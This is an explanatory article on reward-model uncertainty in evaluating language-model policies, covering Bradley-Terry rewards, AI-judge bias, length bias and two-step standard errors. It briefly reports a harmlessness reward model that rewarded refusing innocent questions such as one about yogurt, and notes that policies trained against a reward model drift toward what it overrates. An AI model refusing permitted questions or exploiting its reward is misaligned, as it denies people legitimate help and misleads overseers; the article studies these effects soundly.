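# Reward Model Uncertainty in Policy Evaluation

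## What is measured when a learned reward scores a policy?

Reward model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the function that grades an AI system's responses grades them correctly. Developers of language models rarely have people grade every response, because that is slow and expensive. Instead, they collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a function to them, and use it to grade thousands of responses. They then report the average grade, often with an error bar. That error bar usually covers only the random variation from sampling prompts and responses. It leaves out the chance that the function is wrong, which it may be because it was fitted to a limited number of judgements by people who disagree and make mistakes.

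A *policy* is a system that produces responses or actions, here usually a language model with fixed settings. A *reward model* is a function learned from human or AI judgements that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. Engineers usually build one by replacing a pretrained language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single score. An *AI judge* is a general-purpose language model used for the same purpose without the special training. It reads the response together with grading instructions and returns a score or picks the better of two responses.

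The *policy value* is the average true reward of a policy's responses over a stated population of prompts:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

A policy's value is the average true reward $r(x,y)$ over prompts $x$ drawn from the population $\rho$ and responses $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$. The population is part of the definition because the same model may do well on cooking questions and badly on tax law. Nobody can observe $r$ directly, so the evaluator uses a learned reward $\hat r$ in its place.

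### From preferences to a reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The data point consists only of the annotator's preference for the second answer.

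The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training fits the $\hat r$ that makes the annotators' choices most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, this is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

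Now add 5 to the reward of every response to one particular prompt. All the gaps stay as they were, so all the predicted choices do too, and no amount of preference data could reveal the change. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, put this as a general fact: if $\hat r(x,y)$ fits the data, then $\hat r(x,y) + C(x)$ fits exactly as well, for any constant $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that all these equivalent rewards also lead to the same optimal policy in the usual form of training. People who train models therefore have little reason to worry about the constant. People who evaluate them have more, as putting the shifted reward into the average shows:

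$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y) + C(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[C(x)\big]$$

The extra term depends only on the prompt, so if two policies answer the same prompts, it adds the same amount to both average rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Preference data can therefore identify how much better policy A does than policy B on shared prompts, but not how well either does on its own. An average of 3.2 from a preference-trained reward model means nothing by itself, though it might be informative when compared with another policy's average of 2.9 on the same prompts.

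The constant that a learned reward adds for each prompt doesn't cancel when two policies are scored on different prompts. Suppose the constant is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for chat prompts, and two identical policies do equally well on coding and chat. If one evaluator tests the first policy on 70% coding prompts and another tests the second on 30%, with chat prompts making up the rest, the scores will differ by 0.4 only because the mix of prompts differs.

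Only the zero point floats in this way. The unit is fixed, because a gap of 1 always corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the annotator prefers the better response. (This also means that careless annotators, whose choices are closer to coin flips, produce smaller gaps for the same responses.)

Developers often set the zero point by convention. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty in training that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, and Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifted rewards to average zero on each prompt. These conventions make reward models easier to combine, but the zero is the developer's choice and doesn't come from the annotators. Two other methods avoid this problem. Annotators can rate single responses, for example for toxicity or factual accuracy, which does set a level. Or the evaluator can report a *win rate*, the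 share of prompts on which the policy's response outscores a reference policy's response. A win rate uses only gaps within a prompt, so adding a constant to every reward on that prompt doesn't change it.

The Bradley-Terry model may also be false of the people it describes. Someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley-Terry reward matches the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which responses the annotators compared. Two teams could therefore survey the same people about different responses and end up with different rewards, even with unlimited data. For this reason, "true reward" here means whatever judgement the evaluator has declared to be the standard, such as an expert's rating, and preference training is not guaranteed to find it.

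The learned reward $\hat r$ also has no ready-made error bar. Statisticians have had large-sample theory since 1957 for the original Bradley-Terry setting, in which a fixed set of players meet each other. That theory doesn't directly apply to a reward model, which has to score responses that nobody has compared. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the existing theory for deep networks doesn't directly apply either.

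### The usual error bar

Suppose an evaluator has an AI judge grade a policy on 400 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores have a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 2. The basic statistical terms apply to this example as follows.

- *Bias* is the amount by which an estimate misses on average, however often one repeats the work. A judge that gives every response half a point too much has a bias of 0.5.
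- *Variance* measures how much the estimate scatters from one repetition to the next. Fresh sets of 400 prompts might give 6.9, then 7.1, then 7.0.
- The *standard error* is the square root of that variance, which puts it back in the units of the score. Here it is $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$.
- A *confidence interval* is a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions. The 95% interval here is $7.0 \pm 1.96 \times 0.1$, or about 6.8 to 7.2.
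- *Interval coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval really does contain the true value. If only 830 of 1,000 such intervals contain it, coverage is 83%, whatever the label promises.

The common procedure, used in the example, is to average the scores over prompts and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts. The usual reference for language models is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. It splits the score on each question into $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the noise from its giving different answers on different tries. The standard error of the mean is then $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$.

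Much of Miller's paper concerns cases where this simple version goes wrong or wastes information. Questions often come in groups, as when a reading test asks several questions about each passage, and then they aren't independent draws. On DROP, one such test, allowing for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should analyse the difference question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing removes a third of the variance. Asking for several answers to each question reduces the $\epsilon_i$ part, but not the variation between questions. Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time.

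All of these formulas take the scores $s_i$ as given. That is reasonable for the tests Miller mostly discusses, where the score comes from an answer key to a maths problem or a quiz. If a learned reward supplies $s_i$, the scores include its errors, and the formulas have no term for them. A judge that scores every answer half a point too high produces the same spread, and so the same error bar, as a perfect judge.

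Later guidance is mostly about other matters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept intervals of Miller's kind for tests with thousands of items but argue that they usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically, below a few hundred. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple interval is valid for the wider universe but too wide for the fixed questions, where the choice of questions is not a source of error. Evaluators should therefore state which accuracy they are estimating before they compute the interval, and it is at least as important that they state which reward they are estimating.

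*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to addressing this problem. It is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to validate AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader for bias and calibration, and report standard errors or intervals. It also suggests, as an option, prediction-powered inference, which corrects automatic scores with a small set of human labels. But it discusses judges and intervals separately and does not require the reported interval to include the judge's error, so an evaluator could follow both recommendations and still publish an error bar that omits it.

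### The score and the value

So there are two quantities that an average of learned rewards might estimate. One is the policy's average under this particular reward model, $S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)]$, which can go by the name of the *score*. The other is the *value*, $V(\pi)$, the average under the true reward. An evaluator who offers the sample average $\bar s$ as an estimate of the value is using a *plug-in estimate*, with the learned reward put in place of the true one. Its error has two parts:

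$$\bar s - V(\pi) = \big[\bar s - S(\pi)\big] + \big[S(\pi) - V(\pi)\big]$$

The left bracket is *second-step error*, the sampling error from scoring the policy on a finite number of prompts and responses. The right bracket is the effect on the average of *first-step error*, the error in the learned reward. The usual standard error describes only the left bracket.

A confidence interval for a policy's average score fully describes the uncertainty in that average. Once the reward model is frozen, it is a fixed function, and the average of a fixed function over a few hundred or more independent draws has a valid confidence interval. This is true even if the function is a poor measure of quality. A function that counted commas would give an equally valid interval for the average number of commas.

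And there are sound reasons to want the score. A team that trains a model for weeks needs to know whether tonight's version does better than last night's by the same yardstick. Someone who repeats a published evaluation should be able to get the published number. The International Network's document says that scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always stay the same across the models under comparison, since otherwise differences in judging pass for differences in output. A frozen reward model meets that demand better than a changing panel of annotators. (An AI judge that a company serves over the internet meets it only as long as the company leaves the model alone, which is one reason to record the exact version and grading prompt.)

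Research on reward models uses fixed scorers in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against small reward models and graded the results with a larger one. On summaries, the larger model agreed with held-out human preferences 79.5% of the time, compared with an average of 71.4% for the best of the smaller sizes. The researchers cared about more than the larger model's score, however, and worried that it might share the small models' errors because it was trained on the same data. So they also computed win rates with a separate AI judge that had not been trained on those data.

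A rough test separates the two kinds of claim. Suppose a second reward model, trained the same way on fresh judgements from the same people, reversed the result. If that would be evidence against the claim, the claim is about the value. The reversal would not be evidence against "Version 12 scores higher than version 11 under our reward model", but it would be evidence against "Version 12 is more helpful", "this model is safer than its predecessor" or "the training worked". Alignment evaluations are nearly always meant to support claims of this second kind.

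*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges with minimal edits to a text, using human annotators to establish which way each edit should move the verdict. The judges tended to notice when an edit made a claim cover more situations, but largely missed it when an edit made the claim more certain about the situations it already covered. A developer using such a judge to test whether a new model overstates its case less often than the old one could get a narrow, valid interval around a score difference of zero even if the new model had become much more overconfident. High agreement with human labels would not rule this out. In five public label sets, predictors that read only the surface form of the text reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels.

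More prompts don't fix this, and they make the interval less likely to contain the value. If the earlier judge, with a standard deviation of 2, scores this policy 0.1 too high on average on the ten-point scale, then with 400 prompts the standard error is also 0.1, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time. Coverage falls to about 48% with 1,600 prompts and about 2% with 6,400. The same interval covers the score 95% of the time at all three sample sizes. Two-step estimation theory gives a wider standard error that accounts for the part of the problem caused by having too few judgements, and trusted labels (costly judgements taken as the truth, such as an expert's) can reveal the rest.

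A reward model trained only on preferences can't support a claim about an absolute level, such as "fewer than one response in a hundred is harmful", at any sample size. Such a claim compares one policy with a fixed threshold, so the constant $C(x)$ doesn't cancel as it does when two policies are compared. To support the claim, someone has to label individual responses as harmful or not.

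## How does an error in the reward become an error in a policy comparison?

Take one response to one prompt and subtract its true reward from its learned reward. The result, $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)$, is the *reward error* for that response. It is positive where the reward model is too generous and negative where it is too harsh. The score and the value are averages over the same prompts and responses, so subtracting the value from the score gives

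$$S(\pi) - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\,]$$

Sampling error aside, a plug-in estimate is wrong by exactly the reward model's average error on the responses that the evaluated policy gives. This holds however the developers trained the reward model and however large its errors are. Errors on other responses don't affect the estimate. For example, if a reward model overrates answers in Latin, this doesn't change the estimate for a policy that never writes Latin.

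A reward model can therefore be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model that gave high rewards for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which had played no part in training, penalised the same refusals. The first model's error inflates the score of a policy that refuses the yogurt question, but not the score of one that answers it. The error also depends on the prompts, and it disappeared on a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing was correct.

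For pass-or-fail grading, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, call the average error the *judge bias* and split it into bad responses that pass and good responses that fail:

$$\text{judge bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

Here $b$ is the share of the policy's responses that are truly good, $p$ is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and $q$ is the share of bad responses that it fails. Suppose a safety judge passes 95% of safe responses ($p = 0.95$) and fails 80% of unsafe ones ($q = 0.8$). It scores a policy that is safe 60% of the time ($b = 0.6$) at 65%, and one that is safe 90% of the time ($b = 0.9$) at 87.5%. The judge has the same error rates on both policies, but it overstates the worse policy's safety by 5 points and understates the better one's by 2.5, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 22.5.

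### The worst case

If the reward error is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, its average can't be either, so the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the value. The bound grows when a policy acts over many steps and earns a reward at each. Evaluators often *discount* later rewards in such tasks, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The errors then add up in the same way:

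$$|S(\pi) - V(\pi)| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total can be off by up to 100 times the largest error at a single step. The largest possible total is also 100 times the largest single-step reward, so the error is no bigger as a share of it. The bound on this error is one of two terms in the *simulation lemma*, a standard result about evaluating a policy with an inaccurate model of its environment. The other term covers errors in predicting the next state and is zero when only the reward is wrong.

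In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) construct a case that reaches the bound, which shows that it can't be improved in general. When only the reward is wrong, their case amounts to an agent that stays in one state forever and earns a true reward of 1 at every step, while the learned reward is $1-\varepsilon$, too low by the full $\varepsilon$ each time.

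Real errors rarely line up like that, so the bound is usually loose. The largest error may belong to a response that the policy never gives, and overrated responses partly offset underrated ones. There may also be no usable $\varepsilon$ to put into the formula. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward error can grow without limit even when a Bradley-Terry reward model fits its training data perfectly. One reason is that preference data leave the constant $C(x)$ undetermined, which can make the bound infinite without affecting a comparison on shared prompts.

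Long tasks can come closer to the worst case. Suppose a reward model overestimates the reward by 0.05 at every step, with no discounting. An agent that finishes in 10 steps gains 0.5 from the error, while one that takes 30 steps gains 1.5. The error shifts the comparison by 1 point in favor of the slower agent, even though it is the same at every step.

### Which errors cancel

For two policies A and B, subtracting one identity from the other gives the error in the comparison:

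$$\big[S(A) - S(B)\big] - \big[V(A) - V(B)\big] = \mathbb{E}_A[e] - \mathbb{E}_B[e]$$

If the reward model overestimates the reward of both policies by half a point, the errors cancel and the comparison is correct. If it overestimates A's reward by $\varepsilon$ and underestimates B's by $\varepsilon$, the estimated difference between them is off by $2\varepsilon$.

AI judges make both kinds of error. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, and then grade all the answers from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash gave every model between 1.0 and 1.7 points more than GPT-5.2 did. The part of this difference that is the same for every model cancels in a comparison, but the rest does not. GPT-5.2 put its own answers 0.47 points ahead of Gemini's, while Gemini put its own 0.17 points ahead of GPT-5.2's. At least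 one of them must be wrong about the gap, but without human grades the data can't show which.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five AI judges with human voters on 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If each judge had made the same error for every system, all five would have ranked the nine systems as the voters did. Instead, their rank correlations with the voters ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Under GPT-6 Luna's judgments, the win rate of Anthropic's systems was about 24 percentage points higher than under the voters', and that of Google's systems was 11 points lower. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while two newer Claude models acting as judges ranked it fourth. These differences are errors only if voters' preferences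 are the declared standard, because people don't always prefer the correct answer.

Reward errors often fail to cancel because they depend on style, and policies differ in style. If one policy writes long answers with headings and bullet points and another writes two plain sentences, a judge biased toward formatting makes a different average error on each. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that this bias could put models at a disadvantage merely because their training text contained less formatting.

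### A ranking reversed by length

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, quality and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The true weights are 1.0 for quality and 0 for length, but the reward model has learned 0.9 and 0.2. A policy's value then depends only on its *feature expectations*, the average quality and length of its responses.

| | Quality | Length | True value | Learned score | Average error |
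|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.61 | +0.11 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| A minus B | −0.10 | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.13 |

B is truly better by 0.10, but the learned reward puts A ahead by 0.03. With a linear reward, the error in the comparison is the error in each weight times the difference in that feature, added up:

$$(0.9 - 1.0)(-0.10) + (0.2 - 0)(0.60) = 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13$$

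Nearly all of the error in the comparison comes from length. The quality weight is off by half as much as the length weight, but this has little effect on the comparison because the policies hardly differ in quality. If B's answers were as long as A's, the length error would cancel and the learned reward would put B ahead by 0.09. At the actual lengths, any learned length weight above 0.15 reverses the ranking.

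Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a general version for single responses. A judge that rewards style ranks a worse response above a better one whenever the quality gap is smaller than the style gap times the weight the judge puts on style. They also measured that weight in fifteen AI judges by adding authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to factual answers. When two answers were equally good, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the padded one. Most of the stronger judges, such as GPT-5.1, showed little of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the relative length of responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts. Evaluators should therefore test a particular judge for length bias before assuming it is biased.

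The true weight on length is also not always zero. In one set of machine-written summaries that people had rated, longer summaries really were better on the whole. When Xu and colleagues corrected the rankings of these summaries for length, the share of the best summaries they identified fell from 52% to 43%.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't settle it

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of new comparisons in which it prefers the same response as the human. The reward model in the example would do well on this test, scoring 93% if the responses in the test pairs differed in quality and in length by independent, normally distributed amounts with the same spread. The model misorders a pair only when the worse response is longer by more than 4.5 times the quality gap. The difference in average length between A and B is six times the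 difference in average quality, which is above that threshold.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps, which an average depends on. Imagine that A is better by 3 on half the prompts and B is better by 1 on the other half, so that A is ahead by 1 on average. A reward model that learns gaps of 1 and 2 instead gets the winner right on every prompt, for an accuracy of 100%, and still puts B ahead by 0.5. (A win rate would avoid this particular error, since each policy wins half the prompts under both rewards.)

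A judge that gives pass-or-fail scores can't misjudge the size of the gap between two responses, but Dorner and colleagues show that it can still rank two policies wrongly even when it usually agrees with the truth. If it agrees on 85% of each policy's responses, its mistakes on the other 15% could raise one policy's score by 15 points and lower the other's by 15. In general, an agreement rate of $r$ guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 30 points in this example. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so a guarantee would require more than 99% agreement on each model. This is the worst case, and a judge whose mistakes fall evenly on both policies will do much better.

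The same paper describes a realistic way for the mistakes to line up. Suppose an evaluator has no answer key for an exam and uses a judge's answers instead, and that every model under test is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where a model scores a point only by repeating the judge's mistake. If each question has two possible answers, the ranking is exactly reversed. Dorner and colleagues illustrated the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 answers 84% of the questions correctly, but it reversed the order of Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical versions of it, created by correcting some of its wrong answers. When Llama 3 70B, which is right 79% of the time, judged ten real models, the order was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

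Finally, the responses in held-out pairs usually come from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead when the policy's own responses differ from those in the benchmark. By the identity, only reward errors on the policy's own responses affect the comparison. Those responses may be especially different if the policy was trained against the reward model, since training pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates.

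### Random and systematic error

Whether a developer can fix a reward error by collecting more preference data depends on where the error came from. Let $r_\infty$ be the reward that the same training method would reach with unlimited judgements from the same source. Then

$$\hat r - r = (\hat r - r_\infty) + (r_\infty - r)$$

The left bracket is *random error*, which comes from the limited sample of judgements. The right bracket is *systematic error*, which would remain no matter how many judgements the developer collected.

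The length weight of 0.2 could come from chance or from a real preference among the annotators. The annotators may have cared only about quality, but the sample was small and the longer answers happened to win. A fresh batch of judgements might then give a weight of 0.05 or −0.1, and four times as many judgements would roughly halve the typical error. (Two-step estimation theory turns this scatter into a standard error.) If the annotators really did like long answers, more judgements would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise, and the ranking would stay reversed. Scoring the policies on more prompts doesn't help in either case.

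Systematic error can come from the preference model. Kallus (2025) notes in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that assuming the wrong *link function*, the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, can bias the inferred reward. Suppose annotators choose at random a tenth of the time, whatever the responses are. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model would learn a gap of about 0.89 where the true gap is 1, and about 2.3 where it is 3. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, so a policy that is much better on a few prompts can wrongly score below one that is slightly better on many, even though the model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

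Biased annotators and biased AI judges are another source of error. According to Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, no amount of additional data can remove position, length or self-preference bias. In Han and Kim's study, voters had a clear preference between the systems in 23 pairs. Two of the judges needed only 25 verdicts to recover that preference reliably on 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna, run with its reasoning turned off, failed on 16 of the 23 even with up to 100 verdicts. It wasn't especially erratic. When the researchers repeated a sample of the comparisons, it gave the same verdict all three times in 81% of them.

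Xu and colleagues prove that a judge's length bias can't be estimated by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model when each response has its own unknown quality. Raising the quality of every long response by some amount and lowering the judge's length weight by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether long responses won because they were better or because they were long. In their tests with real judges, 26 times as many comparisons still provided no evidence about the length weight. Comparing a short and a long version of the same content did provide evidence, since any preference between those two has to come from the length.

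Poor *overlap* between the preference data and the responses being scored has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues explain that, for linear rewards, comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences between the compared responses. If the two responses in every training pair were equally long, the data couldn't determine the weight on length, and its learned value would depend on the training method's defaults. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't change that. If long responses are merely rare, more data does help, but slowly, because a kind of response that appears in one comparison in a thousand takes 100,000 comparisons to appear 100 times.

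## What standard error does two-step estimation theory give?

Economists studied this problem long before reward models existed. Suppose a researcher wants to know how people's expectations of inflation affect their spending. The researcher has no record of those expectations, so they fit a model that predicts inflation from past data, then use its predictions in a second regression as if they were the expectations. Pagan (1984), in *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*, called such variables *generated regressors* and derived how much their error adds to the variance of the second regression's coefficients. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, gave a general method for computing correct standard errors. They warned that tests which ignore the first step are biased even in large samples, and the correction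 had a major effect on the tests in both of their examples from published research.

An AI evaluation with a learned reward has the same two-step structure. The developer first fits the reward to human judgements, and the evaluator then averages the fitted reward over a policy's responses.

### The general formula

Newey and McFadden, in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, treat two-step estimates in general. Let $w$ stand for the first-step parameters, such as the weights of a reward model, and $\theta$ for the quantity of interest, such as a policy value. Each step chooses the estimate that makes an average equal to zero:

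$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} m(z_i, \hat w) = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g(z_i, \hat\theta, \hat w) = 0$$

Most familiar estimates have this form. For a simple mean, $g$ is the observation minus $\theta$. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, $m$ is the slope of the log-likelihood, which is zero at the peak. Under their Theorem 6.1, $\hat\theta$ is approximately normal around the true value in large samples, with variance $V/n$, where

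$$V = G_\theta^{-1}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(g + G_w\psi)(g + G_w\psi)^\top\big]\; G_\theta^{-1\top}$$

- $g$ is one observation's term in the second step, evaluated at the true $w$ and $\theta$. Its variation is ordinary sampling error.
- $\psi$ is one observation's influence on the first step. The error $\hat w - w$ is approximately the average of $\psi$ over the observations.
- $G_w$ is the rate at which the average of $g$ changes when $w$ changes. It turns an error in the first-step parameters into an error in the second-step equation.
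- $G_\theta$ is the rate at which the average of $g$ changes when $\theta$ changes. Dividing by it puts the result into the units of $\theta$.

The usual standard error leaves out $G_w\psi$, which is correct in general only if $G_w$ is zero. Newey and McFadden's Theorem 6.2 gives a way to check this condition without algebra. The evaluator can ignore the first step if the second-step estimate would still converge to the right value even if the first-step estimates converged to slightly wrong ones. Otherwise, the usual standard error is wrong.

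They illustrate the test with a standard method for studying wages, which researchers observe only for people with jobs. The first step models who works. The second step regresses wages on the worker's characteristics and a correction term computed from the first step. If having a job is unrelated to unexplained differences in wages, the correction term's true coefficient is zero. In that case, errors in estimating the correction term don't matter, and the usual standard error is correct. Otherwise, the usual standard error is too small.

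A learned reward nearly always fails the test. If its weight on length is wrong, the comparison between a long-winded policy and a terse one is also wrong, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

Not every estimated quantity needs its own term, though. *The Asymptotic Variance of Semi-parametric Estimators with Generated Regressors* (Hahn and Ridder, 2010) gives an example in which the first-step error cancels completely. A researcher estimates a regressor, uses it in a least-squares regression with a constant term, and averages the predictions. That average always equals the mean of the observed outcomes, whatever the regressor is. An error in the regressor changes the fitted coefficients, and this change exactly offsets the error's direct effect on the average. A calculation that includes only the direct effect would therefore wrongly add first-step uncertainty.

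When the two steps' errors are uncorrelated, the cross terms in $V$ vanish, and the variance is the sum of the usual variance and a first-step part that can only increase it. Newey and McFadden note that standard software already reports most of the quantities needed to compute this sum. They also describe a case in which the correct variance is smaller than the usual one, but such cases are rare and require the two steps' errors to be correlated.

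### Two policies under a linear reward

Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$, with weights learned from Bradley-Terry comparisons. The evaluator runs policies A and B on the same $n$ prompts, takes the difference between their learned rewards on each prompt, and averages these differences. The value difference is $w^\top d$, where $d$ is the difference between the policies' feature expectations.

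Suppose nobody used the evaluation prompts to train the reward model. (The theorem assumes a single sample, but one can pool the two datasets and let each observation enter only its own step.) The steps are then uncorrelated. In this case $G_\theta$ is $-1$ and $G_w$ is just $d^\top$, because changing a weight by one unit changes the estimated difference by that feature's entry in $d$. The formula becomes

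$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \;\approx\; \frac{s_\Delta^2}{n} \;+\; d^\top \Sigma\, d$$

Here $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the learned weights. The first term is the second-step variance, which Miller's paired formula covers. The second term is the reward model's contribution, which doesn't contain $n$.

The second term disappears when $d = 0$, that is, when the two policies have the same average features. Every linear reward then gives them the same value, so it doesn't matter which reward the developer learned. If the policies' average features differ, the evaluator needs $\Sigma$.

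In the earlier example, policy A writes longer but worse answers than policy B. The learned weights are 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for length, and A scores 0.03 higher than B under the learned reward. Suppose the weights come from 2,500 comparisons and have uncorrelated errors, with standard errors of 0.10 for quality and 0.15 for length. The evaluator scores both policies on 2,000 prompts, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5.

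The second-step variance is $0.5^2/2000 = 0.000125$, which gives a standard error of 0.011 and the usual 95% interval of $0.03 \pm 0.022$. The whole interval lies above zero, so the evaluator would report that A is significantly better. With $d = (-0.10,\ 0.60)$, the reward model's contribution is

$$d^\top\Sigma\, d = (-0.10)^2(0.10)^2 + (0.60)^2(0.15)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.0081 = 0.0082$$

This is about 66 times the second-step variance. The total variance is 0.008325, so the standard error is 0.091 and the corrected interval is $0.03 \pm 0.18$, or about −0.15 to 0.21. This interval contains both zero and the true difference of −0.10, which the usual interval misses.

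If the learned weights differ from the true ones only by chance, the usual interval contains the true difference in about 19% of repetitions of the whole procedure. Scoring ten times as many prompts reduces that to about 6%, because the interval shrinks while the error stays almost the same. The corrected interval barely changes, as the table shows for an estimate that stays at 0.03.

| Prompts | Comparisons | Usual interval | Corrected interval |
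|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,500 | 0.03 ± 0.022 | 0.03 ± 0.179 |
| 20,000 | 2,500 | 0.03 ± 0.007 | 0.03 ± 0.178 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 ± 0.022 | 0.03 ± 0.091 |
| 2,000 | 250,000 | 0.03 ± 0.022 | 0.03 ± 0.028 |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the width of the corrected interval, a benefit the usual interval does not show. An evaluator with money left over should therefore spend it on human judgements here, even though prompts are much cheaper.

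### Where the covariance of the weights comes from

A linear Bradley-Terry reward comes from a logistic regression, so the standard theory for that method applies. Liu and colleagues explain that the learned weights are approximately normal around the true ones in large samples. Their covariance depends on the *Fisher information*, which measures how much the comparisons reveal about the weights. For a comparison $j$ with feature difference $z_j$ and a probability $p_j$ that the first response wins, the information is $p_j(1-p_j)\,z_j z_j^\top$. Adding this up over all comparisons and inverting the result gives $\Sigma$:

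$$\Sigma \approx \Big[\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\, z_j z_j^\top\Big]^{-1}$$

A comparison is therefore most informative when the two responses differ a lot in their features but annotators find the choice hard. If the annotator picks the first response 88% of the time, the comparison carries 42% as much information as one with the same feature difference where the annotator picks it 50% of the time.

The standard errors in the example are roughly what 2,500 comparisons would give if the two responses typically differed by 0.40 in quality and 0.27 in length. The length weight is less certain because the annotators saw less variation in length. This matters a lot because policies A and B differ most in length. If the responses had typically differed by 0.54 in length, the same number of comparisons would have halved the standard error of the length weight and narrowed the corrected interval to about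 ±0.09. If they had typically differed by 0.10, the interval would have been about ±0.48.

So $d^\top\Sigma\,d$ measures overlap for a particular comparison of policies. It is small when the training pairs vary in the direction in which the policies differ, and large when they don't. If the training pairs never vary in that direction, the matrix in brackets has no inverse and the variance is in effect infinite.

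The interval also depends on how the errors in the weights are correlated. If good answers also tended to be long in the training pairs, the annotators' choices can't fully separate the effects of the two, and an overestimate of one weight tends to come with an underestimate of the other. With a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, the interval in the example grows slightly, to ±0.19. It would shrink if A were ahead on both features.

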